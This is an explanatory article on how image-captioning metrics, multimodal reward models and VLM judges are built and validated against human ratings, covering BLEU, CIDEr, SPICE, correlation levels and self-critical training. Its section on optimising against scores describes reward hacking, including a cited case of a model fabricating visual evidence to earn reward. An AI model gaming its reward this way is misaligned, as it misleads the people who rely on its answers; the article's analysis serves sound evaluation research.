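# Lessons from captioning metric failures for judging visual grounding in reward models

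## What captioning metrics, reward models and VLM judges are asked to do

Image captioning means writing a description of a picture. Vision-language models (VLMs) now do this. They take images and text as input and produce text, and they also answer questions about pictures. A person can judge a caption or an answer by looking at the picture and reading the text, but this is slow. *CapArena* (Cheng, Song et al., 2025) collected 6,522 human verdicts on pairs of long captions, and each verdict took 142 seconds on average, or about 257 hours in total. Researchers therefore use programs that return a number or a verdict instead.

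Automatic metrics have largely replaced human evaluation in captioning research. In *Surveying the Landscape of Image Captioning Evaluation*, Berger, Stanovsky and colleagues found 71 automatic metrics in 314 papers published up to 2024. Every paper in their sample from 2010 to 2014 included a human evaluation, but only 94 of the 314 did overall. Multimodal reward models and VLM judges now similarly score the outputs of VLMs, and developers use these scores to train models as well as to compare them.

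### Four ways to score a text about an image

The oldest method compares a machine's caption with reference captions that people have written for the same image. In *Microsoft COCO Captions*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015) paid online workers to write five per image, asking them to describe the important parts of the scene and leave out unimportant details. One of these captions reads "A large bus sitting next to a very tall building." Most early metrics count the n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words, that a machine caption shares with such references. Suppose one system writes "A large dog sitting next to a very tall building" and another writes "A double-decker parked beside a skyscraper". The caption with the dog shares nine of its ten words with the reference, and the correct one shares only the word "a". Later metrics such as CIDEr and SPICE refine the comparison but still compare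 text with text, so the image affects the score only through what a few people chose to mention. Berger and colleagues describe a caption that correctly mentions a blanket but gets a low score from a reference-based metric because no reference mentions the blanket.

A reference-free metric scores the caption against the image itself. The best known is CLIPScore, which Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, built on CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images and captions from the web. CLIP turns the image into one list of numbers, v, and the caption into another, c. The score depends on the cosine of the angle between them, which is larger when the two lists point in similar directions:

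CLIPScore(c, v) = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

The factor of 2.5 only stretches the scores to a range of roughly 0 to 1, since the cosines mostly fall between 0 and 0.4. If the bus caption had a cosine of 0.30 with the photograph and the dog caption had 0.22, their scores would be 0.75 and 0.55.

A multimodal reward model learns its scores from preference pairs. Each pair holds two answers to the same question about an image, with a label for the better one. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, describe the usual construction: take a VLM, replace the layer that produces words with one that produces a single number r, and train it to minimise

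loss = −log σ(r(chosen answer) − r(rejected answer))

averaged over all pairs. The function σ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability. If the answer "a bus" scores 1.5 and the answer "a dog" scores −0.5, the difference is 2 and the model assigns the labelled winner a probability of 88%. Nothing in this loss requires the image. A pattern in the wording that predicts the label without the image, known as a text-only shortcut, lowers the loss just as well as looking does.

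A VLM judge needs no such training. The user prompts a general VLM with the image, the question, one or two answers and some criteria, and the model writes a score or picks the better answer. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a judge compares two answers to a question about the name of a park. One answer correctly states that the image does not show the name. The other gives a name and falsely states that it is inscribed on a bench. People chose the correct answer and the judge chose the false one, although the same VLM, when asked the question directly, replied that the name could not be determined.

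The false inscription is a hallucination, meaning content in a text about an image that the image does not support. Visual grounding means that what a text says, or the reason a score was given, depends on what the image shows. A model that answers "yellow" to a question about a banana's color without using the picture will usually be right, so its answer contains no hallucination even though it is not grounded. Similarly, an evaluator may reject a hallucinated answer because the sentence sounds odd, and its verdict will be the same as one based on the image.

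### What people rate

Researchers check all these evaluators against human ratings, but raters answered different questions in different studies. Some chose which caption was better overall. Others rated correctness, for example on a scale from 1 to 5. In a smaller and more recent group of studies, raters checked each claim against the image.

An overall preference combines several criteria. The annotators in Cheng and colleagues' study weighed precision (whether the description fits the image) against informativeness (how much of the key content it covers), and were told to penalise hallucinations strictly. In one of their examples, a caption that identifies the figure in a mural as a deity or spiritual figure beats one that mentions only a woman, although "a woman" is accurate. Zou and colleagues point out that a rater needs the image to check accuracy but can judge depth and level of detail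 from the answers alone. An evaluator that tracks only detail will therefore agree with many overall preferences.

A metric's agreement with human ratings means little until one knows what people rated. *SPICE* (Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, 2016) compared several metrics with human ratings from the 2015 COCO captioning challenge. For the same captioning systems, BLEU-4, which counts matching runs of up to four words, had a correlation of 0.05 with the share of captions that people found at least as good as a human one, 0.58 with ratings of correctness, and −0.63 with ratings of detail. In some datasets, the raters did not see the picture. For Pascal-50S, a set of 4,000 caption pairs, they chose the caption in each pair that was more similar to a reference caption.

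Claim-by-claim rating is the most direct check for hallucination. Anderson and colleagues break the caption "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court" into six propositions, including that there is a girl, that she is young and that there is a court. Each can be checked against the image. *VCap* (2026) uses this approach in its evaluation. A model lists propositions that a caption leaves out and propositions that conflict with the image, and human annotators confirm or reject each item. This records omissions and hallucinations separately, whereas a single rating would combine them.

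### Two levels of agreement

Three correlation coefficients recur in this literature. All run from −1 (perfect disagreement) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect agreement). Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the metric's scores and the human ratings follow a straight line, so the sizes of the differences matter. Spearman's uses only the ranks of the scores and ratings. Kendall's is the share of all item pairs that the metric and people order the same way, minus the share they order differently. Pairwise accuracy is the share of preference pairs on which the evaluator picks the labelled winner. When there are no ties, guessing gives 50%, and an accuracy of 75% corresponds to a Kendall coefficient of 0.5 over the same pairs.

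Each of these can apply to whole systems or to single captions, and the two answers may differ completely. In the invented example below, three captioning systems each describe the same four images. People rate every caption from 1 to 5, and a metric scores it from 0 to 100.

| | System A: people | System A: metric | System B: people | System B: metric | System C: people | System C: metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
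| Image 1 | 5 | 50 | 4 | 60 | 1 | 40 |
| Image 2 | 5 | 50 | 2 | 60 | 3 | 30 |
| Image 3 | 2 | 70 | 5 | 30 | 1 | 50 |
| Image 4 | 4 | 70 | 1 | 50 | 3 | 40 |
| Average | 4 | 60 | 3 | 50 | 2 | 40 |

The average human ratings and the average metric scores both rank A first, B second and C third, with equal gaps between them, so the system-level correlation is 1 by all three coefficients. Over the twelve individual captions, however, Pearson's coefficient is −0.08, which is almost no correlation. The metric gets six of the twelve comparisons between captions of the same image right, no better than chance, and on image 3 it gives its lowest score to the caption that people liked best. The metric would therefore work well for choosing a system, but using it to filter out hallucinated captions would discard good ones.

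Real metrics show milder versions of the pattern. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) reports that BLEU's correlation with human ratings of translations into English was above 0.9 for systems and below 0.5 for single segments. Averaging cancels random errors but not errors that consistently favour one system, so the ranking of two metrics can reverse between the segment and system levels. In Cheng and colleagues' data, METEOR matched 57.6% of the human verdicts on single pairs and VDC-Score matched 55.7%, but VDC-Score ranked whole models better, with a Spearman correlation of 0.890 against METEOR's 0.785. System-level figures also rest on very few data points. *TimeChat-Captioner* (2026), a study of video captions, compared only five systems, so even the best of three traditional metrics, with a Pearson correlation of 0.55,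 could not be distinguished from chance.

System-level agreement may be enough for ranking models, but training needs caption-level agreement because the score of each output affects how the model is updated.

Neither level shows whether an evaluator uses the image. Cheng and colleagues included a rule that simply prefers the longer caption, and it matched 58.5% of the human verdicts, slightly more than METEOR. (Ties counted as a possible verdict here, and two human annotators matched each other 68.3% of the time.) A more direct check is the image-removal test, which scores the same items with and without the image. Zou and colleagues define an Image Reliance Score for judges as

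accuracy with the image − accuracy without it

On one benchmark, GPT-4o agreed with the human choice on 66.45% of pairs when given the image and 65.46% without it, so its reliance on the image was 0.99 percentage points.

A small difference may mean that the evaluator ignores the image, or that the items are so easy to guess from the text that the image adds little. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which presents a Polish benchmark for VLMs, removes images to test whether its questions need them. The difference is also a net figure, so verdicts that the image corrects and verdicts that it spoils cancel out. What the control measures also depends on when the images are removed. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) distinguishes removing images at test time, which shows what a trained model uses, from replacing them with grey canvases during training, which shows what the model learned from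 the images.

### When the score becomes the target

Everything so far concerns outputs produced before anyone optimises for the score. Once developers train a model to raise the score, or generate many answers and keep the one that scores highest, the outputs change, and the score may no longer agree with human judgments as it did before. Reward hacking means raising the score used in training while the quality it is meant to measure stays the same or gets worse. This concern dates from the start of shared captioning benchmarks. In 2015, Chen and colleagues described "gaming", in which a sentence that people judge poor tends to score highly on an automated metric.

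*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy reward as one that correlates with the true goal over the behaviour of some base system. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy achieves the true goal less well than the base system did. In the paper's traffic control example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes among ordinary human drivers, but a controller that maximises speed can lengthen the commutes.

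A reward can correlate well with quality and still be highest for the worst output. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of a system with three possible outputs. It produces two of them 49% of the time each, with true quality 0.9 and 0.6, and the third 2% of the time, with quality 0.4. The reward is 60% quality and 40% an irrelevant feature that the rare output has in abundance, which gives the three outputs rewards of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. For captions, the rare output might be one full of vivid invented detail. Over the system's normal outputs, reward and quality correlate at 0.88, which would count as excellent in a validation study. If the system generates four outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward, average quality rises from 0.74 to 0.84. With fifty, average quality falls to 0.58, because the rare output appears in 64%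 of batches and is selected whenever it appears. Training that fully maximised the reward would produce only the rare output, with quality 0.4.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this divergence in language models, using a second "gold" reward model to stand in for true quality. The gap between the two scores widened as optimisation continued. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to strong optimisation pushing a model towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where the score depends mostly on surface features. The usual remedy is a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Laidlaw and colleagues show that this can work in theory and in practice, but it limits how much training can change the model.

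Images add another weak point because a model can ignore the picture if the reward barely checks it. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) show a model that earns a high reward for correctly answering a question about a chart while fabricating the visual evidence for its answer. A claim-by-claim check would catch the fabrication, which a check of the final answer would miss.

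For about a decade and a half, captioning researchers have worked with scores that agreed with people but did little to measure whether a text fitted its image. The question is which of those failures multimodal reward models and VLM judges repeat, which they avoid, and which they show in a different form.

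## 2002 to 2016: how captioning metrics were built and checked against human ratings

Berger and colleagues catalogued 71 automatic metrics, but the vast majority of captioning papers used only five: BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR, CIDEr and SPICE. None of these uses the image. The first three date from 2002 to 2005 and came from machine translation and text summarization. Captioning researchers developed CIDEr (2015) and SPICE (2016) after finding that the borrowed metrics agreed poorly with human judgments.

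### Metrics borrowed from translation and summarization

BLEU measures precision, the share of the machine's n-grams that also occur in a reference. It limits the credit for repetition, so a caption reading "the the the" gets credit for one "the" if no reference contains more. Very short captions would have an advantage, since they contain few words that could be wrong, so BLEU also applies a brevity penalty, BP:

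BLEU-4 = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the precision for single words, p₂ for two-word sequences, and so on. BP is 1 if the caption is longer than the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the reference's length and c is the caption's.

Anderson and colleagues show the weakness of this approach with two captions from the COCO dataset that describe very different photographs: "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court" and "A giraffe standing on top of a green field". If the first is the reference, the giraffe caption matches it on 6 of 9 single words, 4 of 8 two-word runs, 3 of 7 three-word runs and 2 of 6 four-word runs. With a brevity penalty of 0.89, its BLEU-4 score is 0.42. When Chen and colleagues scored human-written captions against five references for the same images, BLEU-4 was only 0.217 over the whole test set, though scores for a test set and for one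 sentence are not strictly comparable. The opposite error is just as easy to produce. "A shiny metal pot filled with some diced veggies" and "The pan on the stove has chopped vegetables in it" describe the same image but would score 0 because they share no words.

ROUGE is a family of metrics. Captioning papers mostly use ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing the length of that series by the length of the caption gives the precision P, and dividing it by the length of the reference gives the recall R:

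ROUGE-L = (1 + β²) × P × R / (R + β² × P)

β is usually 1.2, which gives recall somewhat more weight than precision. The giraffe caption and its reference share the word sequence "a standing on top of a", so P is 6/9, R is 6/10 and the score is 0.63.

METEOR pairs up the words of the two texts one by one and also accepts synonyms, words with the same stem and paraphrases. It lowers the score when the matched words are scattered:

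METEOR = (1 − γ × (chunks / matches)^θ) × P × R / (α × P + (1 − α) × R)

A chunk is an unbroken run of matched words, and α, γ and θ are preset constants. The giraffe caption has six matches in only two chunks, so its penalty for scattered matches is small.

Early tests on captions were discouraging. Anderson and colleagues cite a study in which BLEU-1, which counts matching single words, correlated with human ratings at only −0.17 and 0.05. In another, METEOR reached a Spearman correlation of 0.524, against 0.435 for a version of ROUGE and 0.345 for BLEU-1. BLEU did poorly partly because its designers meant it to score whole collections of text. Chen and colleagues note that a single sentence rarely contains a matching run of three or four words, which makes BLEU unreliable for individual captions.

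### CIDEr and SPICE

Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh, in *CIDEr* (2015), kept the n-grams but weighted them by how informative they are. The weight of an n-gram in a sentence is

(its share of the sentence's n-grams) × log(number of images / number of images whose references contain it)

This is TF-IDF weighting, a standard method in document search. In a dataset of 1,000 images, a phrase that occurs in the references of 500 would have a log factor of 0.69. If "giraffe" occurred in the references of 10, its factor would be 4.61. The weights turn each sentence into a list of numbers, g, and CIDEr compares the lists by their cosine, averaged over the m references:

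CIDErₙ = (1/m) × Σ cos(gₙ(caption), gₙ(reference))

CIDEr = (CIDEr₁ + CIDEr₂ + CIDEr₃ + CIDEr₄) / 4

The phrase "standing on top of a" therefore counts for less, and the mismatch between "giraffe" and "girl" counts for more. The COCO evaluation server uses CIDEr-D, a variant modified to make it harder to game.

CIDEr scores a caption by how closely it resembles what most people write about the image. Vedantam and colleagues chose to measure this resemblance rather than human preference, observing that "What humans like often does not correspond to what is human-like". They therefore did not have to decide how much grammar, accuracy and coverage should each count, but a caption that is correct and unusual scores poorly by design.

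SPICE drops n-grams altogether. A parser converts each caption into a set of tuples that name objects, attributes of objects and relations between them. The girl caption yields six, one for each of the propositions mentioned earlier, such as "standing girl" and "girl on top of court". The giraffe caption yields five, none of which match, because a tuple counts only if all its parts do. Its SPICE score is therefore 0. In general,

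P = matching tuples / tuples in the caption

R = matching tuples / tuples in the references

SPICE = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

SPICE pools the tuples of all references for an image, so an invented object lowers the score only slightly. The formula simplifies to twice the number of matches divided by the total number of tuples in the caption and the references. If the references hold 30 tuples and a caption has 5, all matching, the score is 10/35, or 0.286. Adding a dog that no reference mentions lowers it to 10/36, or 0.278, whether or not the dog is in the picture.

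References often leave out things that are in the picture. Chen and colleagues model this by assuming that each person who sees an object uses a given word for it with probability p, independently of the others. All k references then omit the word with probability (1 − p)^k. If one person in five would use a word, five references all omit it 33% of the time, and forty almost never do. COCO has forty references for only 5,000 of its test images and five for the rest.

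*Re-evaluating Automatic Metrics for Image Captioning* (Kilickaya, Erdem and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of how small changes affect scores on the five metrics. The reference caption describes a man in a red life jacket sitting in a canoe on a lake. The first candidate caption describes a man wearing a life jacket in a small boat on a lake. CIDEr runs from 0 to 10 here and the other metrics from 0 to 1.

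| Caption | BLEU | ROUGE | METEOR | CIDEr | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 2.19 | 0.40 |
| With "guy" for "man" and "vest" for "jacket" | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| With "at sunset" added | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.28 | 2.01 | 0.36 |

The rewording hardly changes the meaning, but it reduces the SPICE score to zero, probably because the parser or the synonym list failed. Mentioning a sunset barely lowers the score on any metric, even though nothing in the reference supports it. The scores would be the same whether or not the photograph shows a sunset.

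### Comparing sentences without the picture

To test CIDEr, Vedantam and colleagues built Pascal-50S, which has 50 captions for each of 1,000 photographs. They wanted many reference captions because, in a pilot study, agreement between ROUGE-1 and people rose from 63% with one reference to 77% with five. Most metrics kept improving until about 50 references.

The raters did not see the picture. They chose whichever of two candidate captions was more similar to a reference caption. The instructions did not define similarity, and some raters said they had imagined the scene to decide. Each pair of candidates was compared against 48 references, and three people judged each combination of pair and reference. The candidate that won most of these comparisons became the correct answer for the pair.

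With 48 references, CIDEr gave the higher score to the caption people preferred in 84% of the 4,000 pairs, but its accuracy varied widely across the four kinds of pair. It was 99.7% when one caption described a different photograph chosen at random, 92.1% for one human and one machine caption, 72.2% for two machine captions and 71.8% for two correct human captions. The figure for machine pairs matters most because researchers mostly use metrics to compare captioning systems. With five references, the number most datasets offer, Anderson and colleagues measured accuracy on machine pairs at 64.6% for CIDEr, 66.8% for METEOR and 68.2% for SPICE.

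Vedantam and colleagues also measured how well people do at this task. They used half of the references to establish the winners, then had people and CIDEr predict those winners from the other half. People were right 90% of the time and CIDEr 82%. The raters had the same information as CIDEr and did not see the image. They could tell when a machine caption mentioned a dog that the reference did not, but they could not check whether there was a dog. High agreement with such ratings shows that CIDEr predicts how people compare sentences, but it is little evidence that CIDEr can tell a true caption from a false one. Anderson and colleagues remarked that nobody had studied how these ratings differ from ratings made with the image.

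The SPICE paper's own metric rests on the same simplification. The paper states that for evaluation "the image is disregarded", which makes captioning a purely linguistic problem, similar to evaluating a translation. The analogy is limited because a French sentence largely determines what its English translation should contain, while two good captions of a busy street may mention different things.

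### Ratings of single captions against images

For the Flickr 8K ratings, three experts looked at the images and scored each of 5,822 captions from 1 (unrelated to the image) to 4 (describes it without any errors). People had written all of these captions, but a retrieval system had matched them to the images, often wrongly. The captions are therefore fluent, and their errors come from describing a different photograph. The test has no examples of a typical machine error, such as a mostly accurate sentence with one invented object at the end.

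Anderson and colleagues computed Kendall correlations between the metrics and these ratings. SPICE reached 0.45, CIDEr 0.44, METEOR 0.42, ROUGE-L 0.32 and BLEU-4 0.14. The experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.73. If there were no ties, a correlation of 0.45 would mean that SPICE orders 72.5% of caption pairs as people do, and 0.73 would mean that two experts order 86.5% of pairs the same way. The three best metrics had lower correlations on a second collection, Composite, which has 11,985 ratings and includes machine captions. SPICE reached 0.39 there, CIDEr 0.36 and METEOR 0.35.

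Kilickaya and colleagues repeated the analysis and got somewhat different figures. On Flickr 8K, SPICE had a Kendall correlation of 0.56, clearly ahead of METEOR (0.47) and CIDEr (0.45). On Composite, the three were nearly level, at 0.32 to 0.34. The SPICE correlation on Flickr 8K was 0.11 higher than Anderson and colleagues had found, a larger difference than most of those between metrics in these papers. Anderson and colleagues had excluded 158 captions that also appeared among the references, which lowered all their correlations, but it is unclear whether this explains the gap.

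The new analysis also looked at where SPICE's advantage came from, and found that its scores separated irrelevant captions from the rest very well but did not separate bad captions from somewhat better ones. This fits how the metric works, since a caption of the wrong photograph usually shares no tuples with the references. A dataset with many such captions will therefore favour SPICE.

A further experiment came closer to testing for false content. It used 15,548 pairs of captions, each made up of a correct caption and a distractor. For some distractors, a program replaced the main person or the setting in the correct caption with a random one, for example by turning the man in the boat into a woman in a blue shirt and headscarf. Other distractors were captions of different images with a similar person or setting. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. SPICE was right on 65% of all pairs,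 the lowest figure of any metric, and on only 54% of those with a replaced setting. BLEU scored 73% overall, ROUGE 75%, METEOR 79% and CIDEr 81%. Word Mover's Distance, a measure from document search that matches words by similarity of meaning, scored highest at 83%.

The metric that agreed best with quality ratings on Flickr 8K was the worst at detecting a wrong person or a wrong place. The distractors were partly artificial, and some read oddly ("in a small boat on takeoff"), which may help metrics that count n-grams. Even so, the reversal shows that correlation with overall ratings cannot replace a direct test of whether a metric detects false content.

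### The 2015 COCO challenge

Another large human evaluation came from a competition in which teams submitted captions for the COCO test images. The organisers collected 255,000 judgments on captions from the 15 most promising entries, captions written by people and random captions. They ranked the entries by whether a caption was at least as good as a human one and whether it could be mistaken for one. They also asked about correctness and detail, each on a scale from 1 to 5, and similarity to a human description, but did not use these answers in the ranking.

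Anderson and colleagues compared the metrics with these results using 16 data points, one for each of the 15 entries and one for the human captions. The first three columns below give the system-level Pearson correlations, where "overall" means the share of captions judged at least as good as a human one. The last column gives the caption-level Kendall correlations on Flickr 8K from the same paper.

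| Metric | COCO: overall | COCO: correctness | COCO: detail | Flickr 8K: single captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.05 | 0.58 | −0.63 | 0.14 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.15 | 0.65 | −0.55 | 0.32 |
| METEOR | 0.53 | 0.86 | −0.10 | 0.42 |
| CIDEr | 0.43 | 0.81 | −0.21 | 0.44 |
| SPICE | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

SPICE's lead over CIDEr in correlation with human ratings is large for systems (Pearson, 0.88 against 0.43) but only 0.01 for single captions (Kendall). The two coefficients are on different scales, but the discrepancy remains when Pearson is used for both. In Kilickaya and colleagues' data, the Pearson correlations for single captions on Flickr 8K were 0.69 for SPICE and 0.60 for CIDEr, which is higher than CIDEr's system-level figure on COCO. Averaging over many captions therefore does not always raise a metric's correlation, since it helped SPICE but exposed a consistent error in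 CIDEr.

That error concerns the captions written by people. *Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2016) reports that raters found 63.8% of them at least as good as another human caption, against 27.3% for the best machine entry. Human captions also had the highest ratings for detail and for correctness, where they scored 4.84 against 4.15 for the best of the top five machines. Yet in Anderson and colleagues' comparison, CIDEr ranked them seventh and METEOR fourth, and only SPICE ranked them first. Vinyals and colleagues list them as sixth by CIDEr, third by METEOR and 13th out of 16 by BLEU-4. CIDEr's ranking is odd because the metric is meant to measure how human-like a caption is.

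The same result has appeared outside that competition. Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia (2020), in *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics*, scored each of the five COCO references for an image against the other four, and did the same with a captioning system's output. The human captions averaged 19.5 on BLEU (here out of 100) and the machine's 30.3. On CIDEr-D, the scores were 0.88 and 1.05. This is probably because people word captions differently and pick out different details, whereas a system trained on hundreds of thousands of captions produces the most typical one, which is closer to the average reference than most individual captions are.

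The same mechanism may explain the negative correlations with detail. Each added detail introduces n-grams that lower precision unless a reference describes the same thing in the same words. A short, safe caption avoids this risk. The metrics did correlate well with correctness, and a preference for safe captions might seem useful to a researcher who cares about hallucination. But these correlations are between system averages, so a metric could reach 0.81 without being able to detect any particular mistake.

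### How much fifteen entries can show

Correlations over 16 points are imprecise. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.68 to 0.96 for SPICE's correlation of 0.88, from 0.05 to 0.81 for METEOR's 0.53, and from −0.08 to 0.76 for CIDEr's 0.43. The last two intervals overlap too much to rank METEOR above CIDEr. Vedantam and colleagues had reported a system-level correlation of 0.98 for CIDEr, but over only five systems.

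A single unusual system can also dominate the result. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) studied this in machine translation, where validation studies typically cover 10 to 15 systems. One metric, YiSi-2, had a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings of 22 English–German systems, which fell to −0.01 when two outliers were removed. The metric had given one very bad system a low score but was otherwise uninformative. BLEU's correlation for English–Kazakh fell from 0.85 to 0.58 when the outliers were removed. Outliers can also lower a correlation. Among English–Russian systems, YiSi-2 gave one poor system a very high score and had a correlation of −0.77, which became 0.13 without that system.

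The human captions are an outlier of this kind in the COCO data. The top five machine entries score between 24.6% and 27.3% on the overall measure, far below the human captions at 63.8%. Across these six entries, the published scores give a correlation of 0.98 between SPICE and overall quality. Without the human captions, the correlation falls to 0.68, which could easily arise by chance with five systems. So SPICE's 0.88 is higher than CIDEr's 0.43 partly because SPICE ranks the human captions first and CIDEr does not.

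Leaving out the human captions would be unfair. Mathur and colleagues recommend reporting correlations both with and without outliers, but they warn against reporting only the latter, because a metric that misjudges an outlier has made a real mistake. A captioning metric that cannot recognise the best captions in the set has an important flaw, even if it ranks the machines sensibly. There is some evidence that SPICE also ranks the machines well, since it was the only metric that picked the same top five machine entries as the human judges.

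Comparisons among systems of similar quality are the least reliable. Mathur and colleagues examined groups of four neighbouring German–English systems and found that BLEU's correlation with human ratings was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth, but −1 for the top four. They attribute much of this difference to noise, since people may also be unable to tell such systems apart. In captioning, later researchers had even fewer systems to work with. *Learning to Evaluate Image Captioning* (2018) used only 12 of the 15 entries, because COCO keeps its test references private and the other teams had not submitted captions for the public validation images.

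The challenge therefore supports the fairly coarse conclusions that the n-gram metrics failed to reflect the quality of human captions and that SPICE reflected it better. It cannot support ranking the metrics by differences in the second decimal place, and it does not show that any of them would identify the better of two strong systems.

### The case for the metrics

The metrics' defenders can point to the weaknesses of earlier methods. Human studies were expensive, slow and hard for other groups to reproduce. Some asked people to rate grammar, accuracy and coverage separately, with no agreed way to combine the ratings, while others asked for one overall judgment. A common automatic alternative tested whether a system ranked the right caption highly within a fixed set. Vinyals and colleagues argue that this test becomes less realistic as images grow more complex, because the number of possible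 sentences grows exponentially and a fixed set becomes less likely to contain one that fits a new image. Ranking also cannot score a sentence that a system has written itself.

The COCO server made results comparable on a large scale for the first time. Chen and colleagues built it partly because research groups used different implementations of the same metric. The server processed every team's captions with the same code and kept the test references hidden, and the challenge limited each team to five submissions. Researchers could compare a new system's scores with those of all earlier ones with almost no effort.

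Metric scores were informative when captions differed greatly in quality. On COCO, Vinyals and colleagues measured CIDEr scores (out of 1,000 on the scale they used) of 5.1 for random captions, 36.5 for copying the caption of the most similar training image, and 85.5 for the first version of their own system. An improved version scored 99.8 and shared first place with another team in the human evaluation. They acknowledged that the metrics did not fully capture quality, but concluded that a higher score generally meant a better captioning system. In a small sample of images they inspected, the improved system's captions were better than the first version's in all but one case.

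Researchers can also compute SPICE separately for different kinds of tuple, which an overall human rating does not allow. Anderson and colleagues used this to compare the challenge entries on colours and numbers. The best machine scored 0.063 on colours, above the human score of 0.055, but only 0.033 on numbers, where people scored 0.095 and several entries scored zero. Developers could see from this breakdown that their systems counted poorly, which a single score would have hidden.

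These arguments justify using the metrics to tell poor systems from good ones, but they do not extend to the small differences that papers usually report. Mathur and colleagues found that a gain of one or two BLEU points in translation corresponded to an improvement that people could detect only about half the time. Serious errors can also change scores very little. Caglayan and colleagues replaced every "woman" with "man" in a set of human captions for COCO. This made many of the captions false, but BLEU fell only from 19.95 to 19.63 and CIDEr-D from 0.896 to 0.889. When they instead replaced every "a" with a meaningless placeholder, BLEU fell to 9.20, even though the captions' meaning remained intact.

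Caglayan and colleagues nevertheless call automatic metrics a necessity, and the organisers of the COCO challenge never proposed to rely on them alone. Chen and colleagues hoped to repeat the human evaluation every year because they considered this essential for telling whether new systems were improving or merely overfitting to a metric.

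## 2014 to 2021: what happened when captioning systems were trained on the metrics

The CIDEr and SPICE papers both include a short section on "gameability", since their designers expected people to optimise for the metrics. Vedantam and colleagues designed a variant of CIDEr, called CIDEr-D, to be harder to game, and it later became the usual training reward.

### The designers' warnings

CIDEr-D changes CIDEr in three ways, each meant to block a particular exploit. One change is that it compares words as written. CIDEr reduces words to their stems, so "fishes", "fishing" and "fished" all count as "fish", and a caption isn't penalized for wrong endings.

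CIDEr can also give a higher score to a long sentence that keeps repeating the words most likely to match. CIDEr-D therefore multiplies the similarity to each reference by a penalty for differences in length:

length penalty = e^(−(caption length − reference length)² / (2 × 6²))

A difference of two words leaves 95% of the score, six words leave 61% and twelve leave 14%. This creates a new exploit, since a system can pad a short caption with a likely word until it reaches the right length. The third change blocks it by limiting the credit for repeated words, as BLEU does. With g again standing for a sentence's list of n-gram weights, the result is

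CIDEr-Dₙ = (10/m) × Σ length penalty × [min(g(caption), g(reference)) · g(reference)] / (‖g(caption)‖ × ‖g(reference)‖)

where "min" takes the smaller of the two weights for each n-gram, and the factor of 10 only rescales the score.

The new version ranked captions almost as the old one did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94, so the defences did little harm. The paper does not show that they work, because it does not train a system against either version. All three defences concern wording, and none makes it harder to score well with a fluent sentence about the wrong object.

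Anderson and colleagues warned that a system could game SPICE by listing objects, attributes and relations without regard for grammar, because the metric assumes captions are well formed. They suggested adding a fluency measure where this assumption fails, but left it out by default to keep the metric simple.

### Self-critical sequence training

Before they were trained on the metrics, captioning systems learned to predict the next word of a reference caption from the image and the reference's preceding words. When such a system writes its own caption, it has to continue from its own words, including any mistakes, which it never did in training. This problem is called exposure bias. The training objective also differed from the scores on the leaderboard. Developers could not simply replace that objective with CIDEr, because a count of matching n-grams does not change smoothly as the model's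 parameters change. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it needs only a score for each finished caption.

Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, introduced the version that became standard. It starts from a conventionally trained model and repeats four steps:

1. The model writes a caption by drawing each word at random according to its predicted probabilities. This is the sampled caption.
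2. It writes a second caption for the same image by always choosing the most probable word. This is the greedy caption, which the system would normally output.
3. A program computes the CIDEr-D score of both captions against the references.
4. The training algorithm changes the model's parameters in the direction

(score of sampled caption − score of greedy caption) × ∇ log p(sampled caption)

The last term is the direction that makes the sampled caption more probable. If the greedy caption scores 0.9, a sampled caption that scores 1.2 gives a factor of +0.3 and becomes more likely, while one that scores 0.5 gives a factor of −0.4 and becomes less likely. Subtracting the greedy score as a baseline makes the updates much less noisy without changing their average direction. The model receives the image as input, but the reward only compares the caption with the references.

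On the COCO server, the method raised the best CIDEr score from 104.9 to 114.7 (papers usually multiply these scores by 100). The earlier record belonged to a different system, so the gain is not due to the training method alone. A fairer comparison comes from a public test set, where the new training raised the score of one group of four models from 106.5 to 115.2.

Rennie and colleagues also trained a simpler model on each metric in turn. The first row below gives its scores after conventional training, and the other rows show how much training on each metric changed them:

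| Trained on | Change in CIDEr | Change in BLEU-4 | Change in ROUGE-L | Change in METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference captions only (starting scores) | 90.9 | 28.6 | 52.3 | 24.1 |
| CIDEr | +15.4 | +3.3 | +2.0 | +1.4 |
| BLEU | +3.5 | +4.6 | +1.6 | +0.5 |
| ROUGE-L | +6.8 | +3.0 | +3.1 | +0.4 |
| METEOR | −10.4 | −3.3 | −1.0 | +1.8 |

Each metric rose most when the model trained on it. Training on METEOR lowered the other three scores. Training on CIDEr gave the largest gains overall, which is why Rennie and colleagues concentrated on it. But all four metrics compare words with the same references, so a rise in all of them is weak evidence of better captions. The paper relies on these scores and selected examples, without human ratings.

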